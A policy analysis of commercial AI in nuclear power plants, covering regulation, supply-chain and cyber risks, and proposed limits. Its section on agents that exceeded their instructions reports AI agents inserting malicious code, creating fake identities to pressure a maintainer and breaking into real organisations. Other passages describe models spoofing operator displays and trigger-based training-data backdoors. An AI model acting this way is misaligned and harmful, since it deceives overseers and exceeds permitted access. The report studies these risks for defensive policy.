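The result for the utility in the example would be similar in Britain. It could probably introduce the adviser through its own process if the safety case supported it, but it would need ONR's agreement for the rod controller. The main difference is that a British utility has to build more of the argument itself, while an American one can begin with specific requirements, such as the minimum crew. This makes British law easier to apply to new technology, but it also means that when evidence is missing, such as a failure probability for AI, the operator has no fixed requirement to rely on instead.

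The EU's AI Act, by contrast, regulates AI suppliers as well as users. It treats AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in the management and operation of certain infrastructure, including the supply of electricity. Suppliers of such systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep records and design for human oversight. The Act specifically mentions that the people overseeing the system should be aware of automation bias. However, suppliers in this category check their own compliance, without an outside assessor.

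The Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers health and safety. A rod controller seems to meet the second part. But the Act's introductory text describes safety components of infrastructure as protective systems that the infrastructure can function without, which fits a leak alarm better than a controller. An advisory system might count if crews used it to respond to accidents, but not if it only searched old reports. Regulators and courts will have to settle the difficult cases.

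The EU AI Act's high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the change took effect in July. Until December 2027, an AI supplier to a French plant faces none of the Act's high-risk duties, although French nuclear safety law still applies to the plant.

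### Reactors outside ordinary licensing

The Energy Department can authorise its own reactors, including those at its national laboratories, without an NRC licence. Its Reactor Pilot Program has extended this route to privately developed test reactors. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, can authorise reactors for military use. In August 2026 the Army's Janus programme awarded up to $2.2 billion to five companies to build and operate microreactors at military bases, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*.

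Neither department can approve an ordinary commercial power plant on its own. A 1974 law gives the NRC authority over new demonstration reactors that supply an electric utility or serve to show that a design is suitable for commercial use. It therefore matters whether a project is testing a reactor or demonstrating it commercially, and the difference is not always obvious.

Under guidance described in *Nuclear regulators spell out role in DOE, Pentagon reactor reviews* (Camacho, 2026), NRC staff can observe the two departments' reviews, ask questions and comment, but they do not make the decision. A developer could therefore try AI control on a test reactor or a reactor at an Army base without first meeting the NRC's rules on operators and changes.

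The results can then help it get a commercial licence. On 22 October 2026 the NRC finalised a rule that lets applicants use analyses and test data from the departments' demonstration reactors (Patel, 2026, *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data*). Opponents had argued that this would weaken independent oversight, and NIRS (2026), a group critical of nuclear power, and its allies objected that the proposal would change the safety standard itself. The NRC added a clarification that applicants must still meet every existing requirement and said it would review each application independently (FedScoop, *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*).

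Reusing good test data makes sense for conventional equipment. If a pump worked for a year at an Army base, that is some evidence that the same kind of pump will work elsewhere. Applicants must identify differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. For an AI controller, they would have to list these differences in unusual detail, since even new sensors or a retrained model could make the Army's test record a poor predictor of the controller's performance.

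## Why might national security justify limits on commercial AI in nuclear plants?

US law already restricts foreign ownership of reactors, but it has little to say about who supplies a plant's AI. The argument that national security justifies limits on commercial AI in plants has five premises:

1. A reactor accident or forced shutdown harms the public and the state, not only the owner.
2. Commercial AI brings suppliers, connections and updates that an enemy could exploit.
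3. If many plants use the same product, one compromise can affect them all.
4. Companies bear only part of the loss, so they have too little reason to prevent it.
5. Governments know about threats that companies do not.

If all five hold, plant owners will take more risk with AI than is good for the country. Each is at least partly true, but how far it supports limits depends on what the AI can do and what defences the plant already has.

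### Harm beyond the owner

A release of radioactivity would harm people who have no say in how the plant operates, and the political effects could spread much further. After the Fukushima accident, Japan eventually shut down all its reactors, including many that the tsunami had not damaged. Case Lackner and Zarka (2026), researchers at the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, note in *Balancing Innovation and Nuclear Security for AI and IoT Technologies* that a single accident could slow nuclear development around the world for decades.

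A forced shutdown is usually less serious. Grid operators keep enough capacity in reserve to cover the sudden loss of a large plant, so most customers would not notice if one reactor stopped. But reactors supply nearly a fifth of US electricity, and losing many at once during a heatwave or a war would be a national problem.

The national-security argument depends on either an enemy who could exploit the AI or a failure so widespread that the state has to respond. Harm to the public is not enough by itself. *Nuclear Security and the Nuclear Supply Chain* (Case Lackner and Zarka, 2025), an earlier paper from the same centre, distinguishes nuclear safety, which means protecting people from radiation, from nuclear security, which deals with criminal or intentional acts. If a model misreads a pump because its training data was poor, the NRC can treat that as a safety problem.

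### Suppliers, connections and updates

An AI system depends on more companies than the one that sells it. Other companies may have built the underlying model or supplied its training data, and the system runs on other companies' chips and often their cloud computers. Case Lackner and Zarka conclude that plants can manage the risk from these suppliers but not eliminate it, partly because nobody can trace the whole supply chain. Building a system in-house gives only limited protection, since the plant would probably still rely on the same few models and chipmakers. At the end of 2024, Nvidia had 70 to 90% of the market for AI chips.

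A hidden fault in a model can be harder to find than one in a pump. An attacker might tamper with the training data so that the model behaves normally until a certain trigger appears. Tests without that trigger would miss the fault. The 2026 Vienna Center paper cites research by the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute that found a small, constant amount of tampered data can be enough, so a larger training set would not necessarily prevent the attack.

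Nuclear engineers normally manage this kind of risk by recording where everything in a system came from. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) argues that commercial language models cannot meet this standard because some of the data and human labour behind them is unknown.

Plants already cope with an imperfect supply chain, though. A 1990 US government audit found that more than 60% of the country's operating plants had counterfeit or substandard parts, or suspected that they did. No severe accident followed, presumably because plants test their equipment and do not rely on any single part. The same approach works for an AI tool if other systems can correct its mistakes.

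AI software also becomes outdated faster than a reactor. Reactors built between 1976 and 2009 took an average of 7.7 years to construct, according to one study, and most reactors run for decades. A supplier may drop its product or go out of business long before the plant closes. The operator would then have to keep using software that nobody repairs, or accept a replacement and test it from the beginning.

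The best reply to this premise is that a plant can isolate the AI. If the plant sends its readings to an outside AI system through a one-way link called a data diode, an enemy who took over the supplier could falsify the model's answers but could not use the link to send a command to a pump. Isolation is a strong defence for AI that only searches documents or monitors equipment from outside.

A diode does not isolate a plant completely, because staff and contractors can carry an infected update past it on a laptop. The think tank Chatham House called the complete isolation of nuclear plants from the internet a "pervading myth" in a 2015 report, which the 2025 Vienna Center paper quotes. The Slammer worm entered Davis-Besse through one such gap, a consultant's line. Replacement parts can also add connections that nobody chose, because they often have built-in networking that staff cannot always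 switch off.

The second premise is therefore strong for an AI controller that its supplier can update remotely, but much weaker for a model that the plant has tested, frozen and cut off from outside networks.

### AI in the hands of attackers

Extra connections are a greater risk if attackers are getting better at exploiting them. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests how well AI models can attack simulated networks. One simulation, Cooling Tower, involves a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that no model had completed it. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reported that by May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed it in three of ten attempts.

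The American consultancy Booz Allen tested AI models on real industrial controllers in an isolated laboratory network that imitated a factory. The models achieved all eight attack goals they were given, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026). In one run, a model got from the network's outer boundary into the control zone in just over 16 minutes.

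One model also found that it could send commands to the controllers while showing operators false information. That would be the most dangerous form of perceptual interference, because it would disturb the equipment and hide the disturbance. The models mostly used techniques that skilled engineers already know, but they did in one run what had previously taken several specialists days. The rules required them to wait for human approval before any physical action.

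In December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted weakness. Both models succeeded in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for the newer one, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The simulation was of an office network, not an industrial one, nobody was defending it, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards.

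Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). One of AISI's caveats was that the test network was unusual because it was entirely on site, without cloud services. This is less reassuring for nuclear plants than for other businesses, because a plant's most protected networks are normally on site too.

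None of these tests involved reactor controls. Outside the laboratory, attackers disrupted water utilities in at least seven US states during 2026 and shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days, but nobody has publicly attributed those attacks to AI. Intruders at a Mexican water utility did use Anthropic's Claude to look for a way to the controls. They failed to get in, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*.

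Better AI attackers make each additional outside connection to a plant more dangerous. If a plant has ten outside connections, each with a 1% chance per year of letting an attacker in, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 10%. If AI raises the chance for each connection to 5%, the total rises to about 40%, and the plant would have to cut its connections from ten to two to get back to about 10%. Better AI attackers are not in themselves a reason to limit AI inside plants, because an enemy could use the same models against a plant that has no AI.

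The study that *Yeni Şafak* reports also suggests that limits on plants may be aimed at the wrong companies. Frenos, a security firm with an interest in the problem, asked ten models to plan attacks on simulated water and power systems. The three best commercial models produced workable plans in about 90% of attempts. Among models that anyone can download, the best foreign one succeeded in 36% of attempts and the best American one in 5%. The firm gave the models information about their targets, and some of the plans left out critical steps. If the gap between commercial and downloadable models is real, the companies that run the strongest models could prevent much of the misuse themselves, at least until downloadable models catch up.

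### Agents that exceeded their instructions

An AI system could also cause a security problem without an enemy directing it. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute gave a simulated cybersecurity challenge to AI agents, models that carry out a series of actions by themselves. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*, reports that some of the agents tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source software project and created fake online identities to pressure its maintainer.

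Agents went beyond what AISI had intended in 10 of 122 runs, taking 19 such actions in total. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, according to Mobile Europe. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of detecting the activity and found no real-world harm from it. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, AISI did not regard this as an escape from the test environment because it had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off some safeguards.

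Other incidents that month were more serious, though they did not involve reactor controls either. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The research group METR investigated and found that about 700 agents joined the attack. Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

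The agents had broad goals, software tools and a route to the internet. A model that receives four water-level readings and returns a fifth has none of these, so it could not behave that way. The incidents are more relevant to plans for AI that investigates faults, orders parts or manages several plant systems. The incidents also matter indirectly, because plant software may contain open-source code of the kind AISI's agents tried to corrupt.

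DataCentreNews UK reports that, after its incident, AISI decided its safeguards should not depend on a model complying with its limits. That is a good rule for a nuclear plant too, and it amounts to the confinement Bye recommends for AI controllers.

### One product, many plants

NIVA, the document assistant, is already available across the North American nuclear fleet. An enemy who can attack a shared supplier has to do the work only once, instead of separately for each plant, and can choose when to use the access.

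Using several suppliers makes it less likely that an enemy could reach every reactor but more likely that it could reach some, so the benefit depends on which of these the government is trying to prevent. Suppose each supplier has a 2% chance per year of a serious compromise. If one company supplies all 94 US reactors, the chance that an enemy can reach the whole fleet is 2% each year. If four companies supply about a quarter each, and compromises are independent, the chance that at least one company is compromised in a given year rises to nearly 8%, but the chance that all four are compromised, giving the enemy access to the whole fleet, falls to about one in six million.

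On average, the enemy reaches just under two reactors a year whether there is one supplier or four, so people who live near a particular plant are no safer with four. A government worried about losing a fifth of the country's electricity would still prefer four suppliers, because it has more reason than any single owner to fear a failure at every plant at once.

However, the four suppliers might not be independent. If they build on the same base model, rent computers from the same cloud company or copy the same open-source code, they can fail together. Small suppliers may also have weaker security than one large supplier, which can hire more specialists. Using several suppliers helps only if someone checks what they have in common, and an individual plant has little ability to do that.

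What the shared product does matters more than how many plants use it. If an enemy compromised a shared rod controller, many reactors might shut down on the same day, whereas a compromised document assistant might give staff across the fleet bad answers, but the reactors would keep running.

### Who pays?

In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what the nuclear industry must pay for damage outside a plant. The owner carries about $500 million of insurance for each site. If the damage is greater, every reactor owner in the country contributes up to about $166 million per reactor, for a total of about $16 billion. Congress decides who pays for any damage beyond that.

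Japan's government puts the cost of the Fukushima accident at more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion. If an American accident caused $100 billion of damage outside the plant, the nuclear industry would have to cover about 16% of it. A company that owned only the damaged reactor would have to cover less than 0.2% of the damage.

The AI supplier would bear even less. The insurance covers anyone who could be liable to the public, including suppliers, so a company whose software contributed to the accident would probably pay almost nothing for damage outside the plant. The plant's owner could try to recover its own losses under its contract with the supplier, but software contracts often limit such claims.

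Owners still have a great deal to lose from an accident. The one at Three Mile Island destroyed a reactor that had been in commercial service for only three months, and the clean-up cost about $1 billion. An owner could also lose its licence after a severe accident. All owners have to contribute after an accident at any plant, so they have a reason to watch one another. The cap does little to weaken these powerful incentives to avoid a meltdown.

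Owners have weaker incentives to prevent losses that fall mainly on others. An owner who picks the same AI supplier as everyone else saves money, while the added risk of a simultaneous shutdown falls on the whole grid. If one plant's data leaks and helps an enemy attack another plant, the first plant's owner may never pay anything. The liability cap long predates commercial AI and is an argument for regulating nuclear plants in general. The case for limiting AI in particular rests more on these shared risks and on the fact that the supplier has much less at stake than the owner.

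### What governments know

Intelligence agencies may learn that a foreign state has access to a supplier or is trying to place someone inside it. A utility that compares products on price and accuracy would have no way of knowing this.

The usual reply is that governments should share what they know. They can brief plant staff who have security clearances, and the 2025 Vienna Center paper suggests that a state that cannot reveal a threat can still share procedures that work against it. The NCSC does this publicly. After the December result, it advised organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours, not days, and to take old systems offline if staff cannot properly monitor or repair them.

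Sometimes the government cannot tell a utility why it should avoid a certain supplier, because the explanation would expose the source of the information. This is the strongest argument for a binding order. Such an order is also open to abuse, because neither the supplier nor the public can check whether the threat is real or whether the order mainly protects a domestic competitor.

Governments are not always better informed about AI, either. AISI gets access to some models before their release, but the speed of progress in 2026 still surprised it. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing its hardest test, and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it. The Vienna Center researchers also warn that states revise their national threat assessments too slowly to keep up with AI.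 A rule based on secret intelligence could therefore rely on outdated knowledge of the technology, even if the intelligence is right about the enemy.

### What plant data reveals

Even AI that has no influence on equipment can create a security risk if it gives outsiders data about the plant. Purchase records may show which company supplies a certain valve, which would help someone pass off a counterfeit. Maintenance records may show which backup pump is out of service. Many of these records seem harmless on their own, but AI makes it much easier to combine thousands of them.

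Guerra and Khlaaf also worry about nuclear weapons. They argue that AI companies lack the expertise to recognise and protect nuclear secrets, and that a model trained on them might later reveal them. They point to a proposal for AI-assisted licensing in which Microsoft asked for "real-time and project specific data" as well as historical documents.

The concern is serious for companies that enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel, since both processes can produce material for weapons. Guerra and Khlaaf go too far when they call the knowledge behind power plants and weapons "analogous". For example, a cooling pump's vibration records would not help anyone build a bomb, though they might help someone damage the pump.

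The best-known warning about foreign AI came after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. In Power Magazine's *DeepSeek Launch Should Prompt AI Security Reviews Across the Nuclear Industry*, Trey Lauderdale of Atomic Canyon urged plants to tell their staff not to use R1 for work or share company data with it. He also wanted a rigorous review before any plant hosted the model on its own computers. Lauderdale sells AI to nuclear plants, so he benefits if they avoid a cheap alternative, but the advice is sensible and applies to any public chatbot.

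On-site hosting deals with much of this problem. R1 is free to download, so a plant can run it on computers with no outside connection and keep its questions and documents on site. This doesn't show that the model is trustworthy, however. If someone had trained it to give bad advice in response to a certain trigger, it would also do so on the plant's own computers. The plant also has to keep staff from turning to a public chatbot that works better than the approved one. A survey cited in the 2025 Vienna Center paper found that the number of employees using generative AI for a large part of their work was three times what their managers believed, though it did not look specifically at nuclear workers.

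Concerns about foreign access extend beyond China. An American cloud company is a foreign supplier to a plant in Europe or Asia, and many countries require sensitive data to stay within their borders. Case Lackner and Zarka suggest processing data at least partly on local systems, so that less data leaves and what does leave is less sensitive. For most of the AI that plants use now, keeping the data local would reduce the risk more than banning the tool.

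### Bans, conditions and warnings

None of these writers asks for a general ban on commercial AI in nuclear plants. Guerra and Khlaaf come closest, since they consider generative AI unfit for producing licensing documents and say its risks may outweigh any benefit, but their report is mainly about licensing, not reactor control. Some of their evidence is out of date. They cite a test in which GPT-4o and Claude answered fewer than half of a set of factual questions correctly, and much stronger models have since replaced both. Their objections about untraceable data and the loss of nuclear secrets do not depend on how accurate the models are, so newer models weaken them less.

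Both Vienna Center papers predict that AI will benefit plants and support its continued use, subject to conditions. The first says that humans must keep the authority to make decisions in high-consequence uses, and calls for AI and cybersecurity experts to take part in buying and approving AI systems. The second suggests limiting AI to advice and analysis, and recommends removing opportunities for digital systems to affect fundamental safety functions. It also calls for plants to include the cost of security when they decide whether an AI system is worthwhile.

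Lauderdale's article is a warning with some practical advice. He asks plants to review DeepSeek's model but does not call on the government to ban it.

### The security case for faster adoption

Supporters of faster adoption also appeal to national security, arguing that limits on AI would weaken it. They say a country needs plentiful electricity for its industry, armed forces and AI data centres, and that it will fall behind China if it cannot build and run reactors quickly.

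Guerra and Khlaaf dispute this appeal to an "AI arms race", which they believe politicians and companies are using to weaken safety standards. They also point out that AI companies want between 5 and 50 gigawatts of additional nuclear power by 2028, but a large reactor produces about one gigawatt and often takes 10 to 20 years to develop. Faster paperwork might save some of that time, but it would not be enough to complete many new reactors by 2028.

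AI could increase output sooner at existing plants. The American fleet has a capacity of roughly 97 gigawatts, so a 1% increase in output would add about as much electricity as one new large reactor. But American reactors already produce more than 90% of what they could if they never stopped, which leaves limited room for improvement. Most of the gain would probably come from better maintenance and shorter refuelling stops, and neither requires AI to control the reactor.

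The comparison with China is a better argument for faster construction than for AI in control rooms. China has far more reactors under construction than the United States, mainly because it builds similar designs one after another. If a lack of AI were holding back American reactors, the quick adoption of AI document assistants at American plants would already have helped.

The best security argument for adoption is that AI also helps defenders, and a plant barred from using commercial models would still face attackers who could use them. Over two weeks, AISI staff used advanced models to look for faulty settings in a test version of their research platform, and they found and fixed several real problems. The 2026 Vienna Center paper also predicts that AI will help plants detect intruders and recognise suspicious patterns across separate systems.

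A defensive tool can work with very little access. It could examine a copy of the plant's network settings on a separate computer and give its findings to an engineer, who would decide what to change.

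## Which limits have been proposed, and would they reduce the risk?

Limits on AI in nuclear plants could range from keeping it out of the protection system to allowing only government-run AI. Hardly anyone has proposed such limits specifically for nuclear plants. The closest precedents are laws, official guidance and contract terms on AI in critical infrastructure such as power, water and transport.

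### State laws

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) applies when AI controls all or part of a critical infrastructure facility. The company using the AI must write a risk management policy that considers a recognised standard, but it can do so after it starts using the AI. A plan prepared under federal rules also counts as compliance. The Act names no penalty and no agency to check that the policy exists. It also exempts software that gives information or recommendations in ordinary language, if a usage policy forbids unlawful content. A chatbot that advised a control room crew would probably be exempt.

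An earlier version of the bill would have required companies to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*. Legislators removed this requirement, although the ability to switch off a faulty controller would help a crew more than a policy document would.

The Act is mainly meant to protect computing from regulation. State and local governments in Montana may restrict lawful private computing only when the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. ALEC Action, which promotes model laws to state legislators, defends this approach in *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute*. It wants governments to respond to evidence of threats and to illegal conduct instead of regulating the technology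 itself. That is reasonable for most software, because people can usually repair the damage. Damage from a reactor accident is much harder to repair, so nuclear law makes operators show that a plant is safe before they start it.

Other states have considered similar laws. The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act*, a bill reported out of a House committee, would also require risk management policies for infrastructure that AI controls. New Hampshire's bill, as given in New Hampshire Liberty Alliance's *HB1124 (2026) Detail* (2026), lists such policies among the interests that could justify a restriction. It did not become law and went to further study, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026).

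California considered a stronger rule, SB 833, which would have required a person to monitor the AI in real time and approve each action before the AI carried it out. The state Senate passed the bill 37–0, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 833* (2025). The bill's definition of critical infrastructure included nuclear reactors, but its duties applied only to state agencies, so it would not have covered Diablo Canyon, which belongs to a private utility. A committee held the bill back in August 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025).

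US states have little power over reactor safety. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the federal government controls the radiation safety of nuclear plants, while states can regulate economic questions such as whether they need the electricity. A state that banned AI control of a reactor on safety grounds would probably lose in court.

### Official guidance and company terms

The most detailed official advice is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, wrote it with other American agencies and partners in six other countries. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment.

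The guidance states that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such systems. It also recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can grow before operators notice them. Companies should first check whether an established technology would do the job. If they still choose AI, they should ask whether the product can run on site without a constant internet connection, and make sure they can switch its AI features off.

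Some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need the internet to work, so a plant could acquire a connected AI system by replacing an old device. CISA wants buyers to demand details of any AI in a product, but its advice is voluntary.

AI companies set binding terms for their own customers. Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) have prohibited customers from automating high-stakes actions in critical infrastructure without human review. OpenAI's *Using Operator in line with our policies* forbids customers from using ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks by itself, to automate decisions about managing critical infrastructure without "human involvement". That phrase is looser than "human review" and might cover someone who only watches.

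Google's contracts use broader language. Google's *Acceptable Use Policy* for a non-AI service bars high-risk activities such as "the operation of nuclear facilities". ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms* (2026), a page that tracks contract changes, reports that Google Cloud has extended its ban on high-risk activities to AI agents. Such clauses probably protect the supplier from liability as much as they protect the public. They also leave unclear whether searching a plant's maintenance records counts as operating it.

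An AI company's terms of use are a weak safeguard for a reactor. OpenAI can cut off a customer who breaks its rules, but it may not know what happens inside a plant. It can also grant exceptions to approved partners. A sudden loss of access could also cause trouble if a crew had come to depend on the model.

### Six options compared

The table compares six possible limits, roughly from narrow to wide. Options 5 and 6 are logical possibilities with no known proponent.

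| Option | Closest precedent or proposal | What it prevents | What it leaves open | Cost | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No AI in protection functions | Official advice against safety decisions by language models | An AI error that blocks or delays a shutdown | Bad control, advice, maintenance and design | Very low | NRC |
| 2. Only confined, frozen, on-site models in the control loop | Parts of existing official guidance | Extreme commands, remote tampering, untested changes | False sensor data, unfamiliar conditions, wrong advice | Moderate | NRC |
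| 3. Government approval of suppliers and models | US bans on some foreign technology | Use of suppliers known to be hostile | Honest mistakes, attacks on approved suppliers | High if every version needs approval | Commerce Department for suppliers, NRC for models |
| 4. Independent audit and incident reporting | Proposed nuclear AI observatory, New York's reporting law | Repeats of a known fault | The first accident, faults nobody notices | Low to moderate | NRC, with outside auditors |
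| 5. Only government-run or government-certified AI | No known proponent | Some commercial pressure to adopt AI too early | Most technical failures | Very high | NRC, if independent of the agency that runs the AI |
| 6. Moratorium on AI control of commercial reactors, with research exempt | No known proponent | Wrong AI commands to equipment | Bad advice, maintenance and design | Low now, perhaps higher for microreactors | NRC or Congress |

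### What counts as protection?

A ban on AI in protection functions needs a careful definition of AI. CISA's guidance counts ordinary programmed logic and some existing safety systems as AI, even though they do not use machine learning. A ban based on that definition could outlaw equipment that already protects reactors. A better ban would cover only models that learn their behaviour from data.

The ban would also have to cover indirect uses, such as an AI tool that supplies estimated sensor readings to a conventional protection system. Otherwise a plant could technically comply while its shutdowns still depended on AI.

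An AI system that can request a shutdown but cannot block one is a harder case. It might catch a problem that the conventional channels miss, but it would also cause unnecessary shutdowns. One false shutdown per reactor per year would mean 94 extra shutdowns across the US fleet, and each would place demands on the protection and cooling systems. The plant could get much of the benefit by sending the AI's warning to the operators instead, so banning even this use would sacrifice little.

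Option 1 is easy to justify because it covers the use where an AI error is most dangerous. But it would change little in today's plants, where AI mostly searches documents and monitors equipment.

### Should a model stay frozen?

Freezing a model keeps its test results valid, but CISA recommends regularly updating models with new data because they can become less accurate as conditions change. A plant could do both if engineers retrained a copy elsewhere, tested it and installed it during a refuelling stop. If these stops were 18 months apart, the model could be at least that far out of date by the time it was replaced. If the plant replaced an important pump between stops, it might have to switch the model off until engineers had retested it.

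CISA also recommends setting thresholds at which a plant returns to a system without AI. These would limit the harm from an outdated model if the plant can detect that the model's performance has fallen. The freeze should apply only to the model, because the computers around it still need security fixes. The worm at Davis-Besse spread through a flaw for which Microsoft had already released a fix.

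Requiring models to run on site would improve security by removing the supplier's remote access, but many of the strongest commercial models run only on the supplier's computers or in a cloud. A plant might have to use a weaker model that it can download, which might make the advice given to control room operators worse. In the reactor exam described earlier, a small open model still got about one answer in five wrong after extra training. This hardly matters for a controller that reads a few sensors, because it does not need a large language model.

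Option 2 covers advice as well as direct control because operators are part of the control loop. But limits on a model's output can only partly prevent persuasive mistakes. CISA suggests training staff to check AI output against other evidence, including their own senses and separate vibration or temperature sensors. This would help more with a pump that someone can inspect than with the inside of a reactor.

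### Approving suppliers and models

The United States has already banned some foreign technology for security reasons. In 2024, the Commerce Department banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the country and from updating copies already in use. Antivirus software has deep access to a computer and receives frequent updates. A reactor controller that a foreign supplier could update remotely would raise the same security concern.

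An earlier ban on electrical equipment shows how unstable such rules can be. In December 2020, the Energy Department barred utilities that supply critical defence sites from buying certain Chinese equipment for the power grid. The order took effect in January 2021, but a new administration suspended it within days and revoked it in April. Utilities buy equipment that should last for decades, so they cannot plan around rules that change this quickly.

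Approving a supplier is also much easier than approving a model. It requires a judgement about who controls the company and what access it would have, and intelligence agencies can help with that. Approving a model requires evidence that it works, which no accepted method can provide for most uses that affect safety. Official approval could give plants more confidence than the evidence justifies.

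Case Lackner and Zarka argue that national threat assessments and regulations should account for AI. They also want it to be clear who is ultimately responsible for actions that result from an AI system's output. Model approval could make this less clear, because a plant might argue after an accident that the government had accepted the model.

Strict approval could also make the fleet more dependent on a few products. If it cut the number of suppliers from eight to two, each with an equal share of the fleet, a fault in one supplier's product could affect half the plants instead of an eighth. The government would need to consider each supplier's share of the fleet as well as the quality of its security.

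Supplier approval makes the most sense for AI that moves equipment or that its supplier can update remotely. It is harder to justify for a document search tool on an isolated computer, where the supplier has no continuing access.

### Learning from other plants' mistakes

Verma and Williams propose a global AI observatory for the nuclear sector, to help people anticipate problems before they contribute to an accident. They also want AI use to be declared in all nuclear work, because much of it is now undocumented.

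Declarations would help most with design and licensing, which options 1, 2 and 6 do not cover. Suppose engineers discover that a model sometimes gets the flow through a pump wrong. If a company's records show that staff used the model in 30 of 400 safety calculations, engineers can check those 30 first. Without the records, they would have to check all 400 or guess which ones used the model.

Incident reports are especially valuable when many plants use the same product. Suppose a fault in that product has a 2% chance per year of appearing at any given reactor. It would appear at a single reactor about once in 50 years, but across 94 reactors it would appear nearly twice a year. If the first plant affected reports the fault, the others can act before it affects them.

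Some existing and proposed rules would provide part of this information. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* explains that developers of the most advanced models must notify New York of critical safety incidents. This requirement would not cover most small models that monitor pumps. The California bill originally included an incident reporting system, but its author agreed to remove the system, partly because it might conflict with other bills. CISA recommends that suppliers disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action.

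Reports are useful only if someone acts on them. A relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse 18 months before the accident at Three Mile Island, but the crew there had not learned to recognise the same pattern. An observatory would therefore need staff who could turn reports into warnings, changes to procedures or new training.

Many AI mistakes would also leave no obvious incident to report. If an AI adviser suggests the wrong pump and an experienced operator ignores the suggestion, the shift continues normally. CISA recommends recording an AI system's inputs and outputs, which would let auditors find such cases. But if every ignored suggestion led to a penalty, plants would have a reason to record less.

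The auditors need independence too. Verma and Williams warn that regulators can come to serve the industry they oversee if the two are not separate enough. They want independent bodies to build their own expertise in AI and nuclear engineering. This would be difficult for the NRC, which has been losing senior staff.

Audits and reporting would cost less than most other options and catch some problems that no ban covers. They cannot prevent the first accident, so they are a poor substitute for a separate protection system.

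### What would a moratorium add?

A moratorium on AI control would close one path to an accident completely, as long as plants could not avoid the moratorium by calling the AI an adviser. Suppose a model proposes control rod movements and an operator clicks "approve" for each one. A person formally makes every decision, but if the model proposes a movement every ten seconds, the operator would have to approve 2,880 in an eight-hour shift, which is too many for anyone to check properly.

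The California bill allowed staff to review the AI's actions periodically if approving each one in advance would substantially disrupt its operation. This makes the system easier to use, but it removes advance approval from the fast automatic actions that people have the least time to correct. A moratorium should therefore cover any arrangement in which people cannot realistically reject the AI's commands.

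The exemption for research also needs limits. Experiments on PUR-1 should continue because they provide evidence at little risk. But the exemption should not cover a microreactor that powers an Army base, even if its operators call it a demonstration. It could produce as much power as a commercial microreactor and have the same kinds of accident. If it were exempt, the moratorium would move some of the risk to military sites instead of removing it.

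The moratorium would add less to current US law than it appears to, because a utility would almost certainly already need the NRC's approval before it let a learned model move a large reactor's control rods. The moratorium would replace that case-by-case decision with a fixed refusal. This would help if political pressure might lead the NRC to approve a system too early, but it would do harm if it blocked a narrow, well-tested controller that was safer than the equipment it replaced.

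Linking the end of the moratorium to evidence would be better than setting a date, because the date could arrive before anyone had produced the evidence. For example, a developer might have to show that an independent protection system can handle the worst commands the AI could send, and then operate the controller on a test reactor through a wide range of disturbances.

### Is private use the danger?

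A false pressure reading has the same effect on a model whether the model's owner is public or private. This weakens the assumption that private companies are the main source of danger, which underlies limits on "private commercial use". Public ownership did not prevent faults at Browns Ferry, which belongs to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation. Network traffic stopped two pump controllers there in 2006, and a loose sensing line caused a shutdown in 2007.

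The worst reactor accident in history, at Chernobyl in 1986, also happened under state control. The Soviet state designed, built and ran the plant. During a test, the crew operated a reactor at very low power with several safety functions switched off. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the design of the control rods at first caused power to rise in part of the core. The state's engineers had seen this effect at another plant in 1983, but the crew's operating instructions did not mention it.

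Governments can also be in a hurry to adopt AI. The US Energy Department funds Prometheus, and a department official presented the projection of less than 5% human intervention in normal operation. If the department also ran the AI at commercial plants, it would be both promoting the technology and vouching for its safety.

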